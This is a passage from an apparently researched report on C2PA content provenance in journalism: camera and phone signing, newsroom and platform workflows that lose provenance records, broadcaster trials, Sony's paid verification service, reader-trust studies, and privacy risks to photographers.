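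Apple can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor because it keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture. Viewers' devices check pictures against a locally stored list, much as Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA validators to do. This solves the clean-up problem that Google's design seems to have, but Apple's record could endanger photographers if a government or an intruder obtained it.

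Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS has worked on tools for trustworthy photography since the early 2010s and helped write C2PA's guiding principles. Apple briefed him before the launch. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls the capture method the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. He also praises Apple for not making trust in a picture depend on the photographer's identity, and for planning for the possibility that the system fails.

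Gregory describes a second defence that is less clear-cut than a signature. An AI model scores how closely the raw data resembles the output of a real Apple sensor, and Apple can revoke all of a sensor's pictures if they drift too far from the expected output. Apple keeps how the model works secret, which Gregory finds defensible because publishing the details would help attackers. But secrecy makes it hard for a photographer to contest a mistake. Another reader of Schneier's blog worried that someone might compromise a journalist's phone to get the journalist's evidence revoked.

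The design also concentrates trust in Apple. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected to photographers' anonymity depending on Apple's cloud. Private Cloud Compute has had at least one serious bug, and a researcher received $150,000 for finding it, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). That article discusses the servers' role in Apple's AI features, not reference images.

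Developers also raised the problem of photographing a screen, one of the questions Gregory leaves open. Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for pictures of screens, though independent capture apps have done so for some time. Checking that the data came from a genuine sensor would not be enough, because a genuine sensor did take the picture. Apple could revoke such a photograph once somebody exposed it, but it would then be judging what the picture shows as well as which device took it.

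## News organizations' use of signed cameras and the doubts about adoption

Even if a camera keeps its signing key secure, the signature helps a newspaper's readers only if the record is still attached to the picture when they see it. The picture first passes through a picture desk, editing software, a publishing system and often a social media platform, any of which can lose the record.

### From the picture desk to the reader

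A signed photograph may lose its provenance record when a newsroom imports it. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026) reports from IPTC's April 2026 provenance summit in Toronto that older newsroom tools strip metadata from files on import. A newsroom that may need proof later should therefore store the file exactly as the camera wrote it, before other software processes it.

The picture desk then crops the photograph, corrects the exposure and adds a caption. *Authenticated Camera Capture*, a project description from Starling Lab at Stanford, calls such edits routine and ethical, but the editing software preserves the record only if it supports C2PA. Adobe's video editor Premiere does, but broadcasters' specialised news-editing programs do not, according to *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Kodera, 2026), a report on a second summit, held in Tokyo on 13 October.

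More provenance information is lost during publishing. Converting a video to another format invalidates the hash, and the networks of servers that deliver files to readers often drop the manifest. Kaptur concludes that most newsrooms cannot yet keep an unbroken provenance record from camera to audience. In Toronto, CBC/Radio-Canada and Media Cluster Norway presented a framework, written with input from more than 20 media organisations, that recommends adding the organisation's signature at publication. Later steps overwrite a signature added when the file arrives in the newsroom.

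A C2PA signature now identifies only a product, so a publisher identifies itself with a second signature, separate from the camera's, under a specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). IPTC reported that Tim Murphy of Pixelstream, a company that verifies signed content, compared the C2PA record to the nutrition label on a soup can and the CAWG identity to the brand on the front.

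A publisher can sign anything, including an AI illustration. The makers of the official Toronto summit video, for example, recorded it with a Sony camera that signs its footage and edited it in Premiere, where they added an AI-generated clip signed by Adobe's image generator, Firefly. CBC/Radio-Canada then signed the result as publisher, according to IPTC. CBC's signature covers both the real footage and the AI-generated clip, so a viewer has to open the older manifests to tell them apart.

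Kodera advises newsrooms to require C2PA support when they buy equipment and to measure how many credentials survive their workflow. This survival rate would be much more informative than a successful demonstration, in which engineers choose every tool in the chain.

### Trials

Reuters, Canon and Starling Lab built a prototype that ran from the camera to publication. Earlier systems had often paired the camera with a phone, which meant unreliable Wi-Fi, drained batteries and one more device to manage in a conflict zone. The prototype instead used special Canon firmware in the camera to hash the pixels together with the camera's metadata and sign the result with a key programmed at the factory. Whenever someone changed a caption or adjusted the picture in Photoshop, the picture-management software triggered a new entry in a C2PA manifest, which the system also registered on a public ledger.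 Starling Lab dates its work on signing cameras to 2020–26 but does not give the number of pictures or a failure rate.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) ran a proof of concept at the 2024 US presidential election, according to *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携* (Kuon, 2026). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* mentions that AFP also completed a test of signed photographs with a prototype Nikon camera. AFP is still at the trial stage for video and is working with the media software company Dalet on a second proof of concept, due in the first quarter of 2027, that should deliver verifiable footage to broadcasters.

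The Associated Press has completed testing of Sony's in-camera signing, according to Alpha Universe (2025), Sony's photography site. Such announcements are hard to weigh, since a completed test could involve a dozen pictures or ten thousand. Stout writes in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony's system has moved from field trials in 2023 to operational use in news reporting and at international sporting events.

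Video is further behind. Kodera dates the first camcorder with C2PA signing, Sony's PXW-Z300, to 2025. In Toronto, CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union showed a complete chain for video, from a Sony camera through Premiere and a purpose-built publishing tool to a player that checks the record for the viewer. In September 2026, Sony and Reuters presented a workflow that gets live footage to editors almost immediately with its C2PA record. *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS* (Priestley, 2026) reports the partners' claim that the workflow keeps a chain of authenticity through editing, packaging and distribution. Kodera describes it as a joint exhibit, so for now it counts as a demonstration.

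### Routine use

France Télévisions signs its news every day. Rat (2025), who runs its technology lab, calls it the first broadcaster to do so systematically, in *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA*. According to IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA*, a page on the broadcaster's news site shows the latest 1 pm and 8 pm programmes with a signature. The publisher signs the finished programme, so a viewer can confirm that France Télévisions released it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a camera recorded any particular shot.

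At the Tokyo summit, a Japanese broadcaster revealed that it had been using C2PA in production for a year, IPTC reported. Kodera adds that more of the photographs reaching broadcasters now carry C2PA records, and that this part of the system is starting to work. But Japanese television signals cannot carry the record, so people watching on an ordinary television set don't receive it.

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, uses both kinds of signature on a small scale. Its website displays a "cr" mark that readers can open to see where a picture came from and how it was edited. The feature is in beta and will cover photographs first, then audio and video. Suspilne says the charity BBC Media Action paid for two signing cameras and for the services that transfer and process their pictures, and the certificate company SSL.com donated the C2PA and CAWG certificates. The charity's money for the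 project came from the British government, according to CEETV's *BBC: Providing Ukrainian audiences with content they can trust* (2026).

Two cameras can't produce all the images a national broadcaster like Suspilne needs. Suspilne also wants to use the mark to distinguish its archive material, which goes back to the 1920s, from synthetic content. Readers will therefore have to rely on Suspilne's word that most of what it publishes is authentic, since the signature only protects against tampering.

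### When someone calls real footage fake

Kodera argues that people expected C2PA signatures to help expose fakes, but AI footage has become so convincing that the problem is now how to sign what is real. For a newsroom, the main benefit of signing may be a defence against the "liar's dividend", a term that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined for the way people can dismiss authentic evidence as a deepfake.

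If a broadcaster shows soldiers firing on a crowd and the army says that AI made the video, the broadcaster can offer the reporter's word, other witnesses and an expert's opinion of the pixels. If the camera signed the video, the broadcaster can also give the original file to a rival newsroom or a court, which can check for itself that a particular make of camera signed those frames. The broadcaster only has to keep the original file intact and have one competent person check it. This works even if social media platforms strip every credential and readers have never heard of C2PA.

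Even with a signature, the army can still say that the broadcaster staged the scene or filmed a screen, and a court would have to consider the weaknesses that led Golaszewski and colleagues to advise against relying on C2PA for journalism yet. But the army would have to make a more specific accusation, which is easier to investigate.

Signatures are much less useful to newsrooms for judging footage from strangers, because hardly any of it is signed. The Toronto framework separates material "pushed" by verified internal sources from material "pulled" from the public or outside feeds, and requires people to verify pulled material by hand before it joins the trusted collection.

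### Few cameras sign, and some charge for it

For a long time, many photographers could not buy a way to prove that their pictures were real. In June 2025, Sony announced a beta version of Camera Verify for news organisations (Sony, 2025). The service publishes a web report on how a picture was made. Sony added video in March 2026, again for news organisations (Sony, 2026). On 2 December 2026, it opened the service to individual photographers, for still pictures only.

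To sign photographs, an individual needs one of ten Sony models and a digital signature licence, which costs $24.99 a year. Sony listed only five compatible models in June 2025. Once the licence is installed, the camera signs each JPEG or raw file at capture. To get a report, the photographer uploads the picture to Camera Verify, chooses which details to show (some are compulsory) and receives a link to share. The report shows the issuer, the time of capture and a summary of edits. It can also include a finding that the subject was three-dimensional, though the depth check is sometimes inconclusive.

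Reports use credits. The free plan includes one credit a month, plus 30 bonus credits in the first month, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026). Paid plans provide 30 credits a month for $7.99 or 100 for $19.99. With the licence, the 30-credit plan costs about $121 a year before tax. That is little for a professional, but an amateur has few reasons to pay it until clients or readers ask for proof. Sony now charges for authentication by subscription, much as Kherraz predicted camera makers would.

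Under Sony's terms, Camera Verify confirms how a photograph was created, but not whether "what the photo is claimed to show is true".

Other makers offer less choice. Leica builds signing into several models, but Canon's system is for news organisations, and Nikon's is still suspended. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but haven't released anything, Stout reports. Phones could spread signing much faster, since Google's Pixel 10 signs photos by default and Apple has added its own system to the iPhone 18 Pro.

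California's AB 853 will also increase the supply of capture devices that can record provenance data. It requires manufacturers to offer this as an option on devices produced for sale in the state from 2028. The rule applies only to new devices, so people may keep using their existing cameras and phones without this option for years.

### Platforms lose the record

Most ways of uploading a picture strip its credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Even if a newsroom keeps a photograph's credentials intact, they can disappear when a reader shares it.

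The Japanese company Uravation analysed 31,734 results from its AI image checker and found C2PA records in 5.8% of the pictures, while 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%* (2026). People presumably use such a checker on pictures they already doubt, so little can be inferred from this sample about the web in general. The figures also don't show how many pictures once had a record and lost it.

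Uravation also found that, among pictures whose metadata identified them as AI-generated, the checker's visual analysis gave only 39.9% a score of 70 or more. Visual analysis alone would have missed or been inconclusive about most of these pictures, which supports the case for records.

Platforms have so far put more effort into identifying AI content than into showing that a picture came from a camera. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reported that TikTok announced in July 2026 that it had joined C2PA's steering committee, as part of a package to help users recognise AI-generated content. YouTube is an exception. In October 2024 it introduced a "captured with a camera" label for videos that reach it with an intact record from a camera. Sony's new service for individuals will not help them get that label because it doesn't cover video.

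Angela Pacienza, executive editor of *The Globe and Mail*, told the Toronto summit, "Big tech is not going to help us – we have to help ourselves." Newsrooms can do that on their own websites, as Suspilne and France Télévisions do. Camera Verify gets around the platforms with a link to a report, which stays in the text of a post even when the metadata is lost. But a reader has to notice the link, open it and check that the report shows the same picture as the post.

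Kuon reports that an AFP executive wants to watermark all content, whether or not AI made it. That goes further than the EU's AI Act requires. Watermarks that point to stored manifests would let platforms and readers recover a record that someone had stripped.

### Readers trust labelled news more, for partly wrong reasons

Early research gave publishers some reason to worry. According to *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, a 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues found that C2PA labels on social media helped people detect manipulative content but also lowered their trust in credible sources.

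Trattner and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in late 2024, with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person saw six previews of news articles, three from a well-trusted outlet in their country and three from a less trusted one. In Britain, for example, the outlets were the BBC and *The Sun*. The pictures had either no label, a Content Credentials logo, a short description of the source, or a full account that included edits. Labels made the pictures seem more transparent and credible and increased trust in the outlet. IPTC reported from a presentation of the results that less trusted outlets gained more.

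Kaptur takes this as evidence that credentials work on audiences. They do seem to raise trust, but with 6,114 participants even a small effect can be statistically significant. The researchers also left out AI-generated pictures, so the experiment could not show whether labels help people tell real pictures from fakes. When they lacked details for a label, they made some up, and they used the same placeholder text for edits throughout. Participants had no way of knowing that, and their trust rose because a label was there. A dishonest publisher could exploit the same reaction.

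A smaller experiment suggests that many people misunderstand the label. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues had 202 people in Britain and the United States choose articles from a news page. Some saw a C2PA label, some saw one of two versions of a new label that graded the picture the way some labels grade food, and some saw no label. On a seven-point scale, trust in the picture averaged 4.93 with the C2PA label and 4.81 without one, but the difference was not significant. Trust in the article, which the label doesn't cover, did rise significantly.

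Of the people who saw any label, 44% thought it showed how trustworthy the article was. More may have misunderstood it, because the researchers also accepted "how trustworthy the image is" as correct, although a C2PA record shows only where a picture came from and how it was changed. Readers rarely looked for an explanation, with a click rate of 4% in the C2PA group. Forstner and colleagues recommend putting a short explanation in the label itself.

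The BBC's results are similarly mixed. Its *Does provenance build trust?* reports that 83% of people in a trial trusted the media more after seeing its credentials. But the 1,200 participants had volunteered and answered only three multiple-choice questions. The BBC's other quantitative research found a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some gains among people who don't use the BBC.

### Photographers in danger and people without signing cameras

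A signed photograph can endanger the photographer. The Canon prototype put GPS coordinates and a server's timestamp into the signed file, and this information is useful to secret police as well as picture editors. In Toronto, Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum spoke about the need to protect journalists, their sources and the people in their pictures.

Keeping the camera's signature separate from the publisher's can give photographers some protection. A news agency can archive the camera's original, remove the location and the photographer's name from the published version, and sign that version in its own name. Readers then have to trust the agency instead of checking the camera's record themselves, which seems a reasonable trade-off for the photographer's safety. Freelancers and activists without an agency can't do this, so they depend more on privacy protection in the device, such as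 the design Sam Gregory of WITNESS praised Apple for.

Other people can't sign their pictures at all. Suspilne needed a grant for two cameras, and most people who film an air strike will have only a phone. If editors and viewers come to expect a signature on real news, they may start to doubt these witnesses, even though a missing signature is weak evidence that a picture is fake. Kaye also pointed out that recent validators cannot read records made under early versions of the standard, so even people who signed their pictures may be left without proof.

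The Toronto framework treats such material fairly because it calls for checking unsigned footage manually instead of rejecting it. Newsrooms already do these checks. Murphy became interested in provenance after watching them verify videos from journalists and witnesses by hand during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Signatures could save newsrooms time on their own photographers' pictures, leaving more time to check everyone else's.
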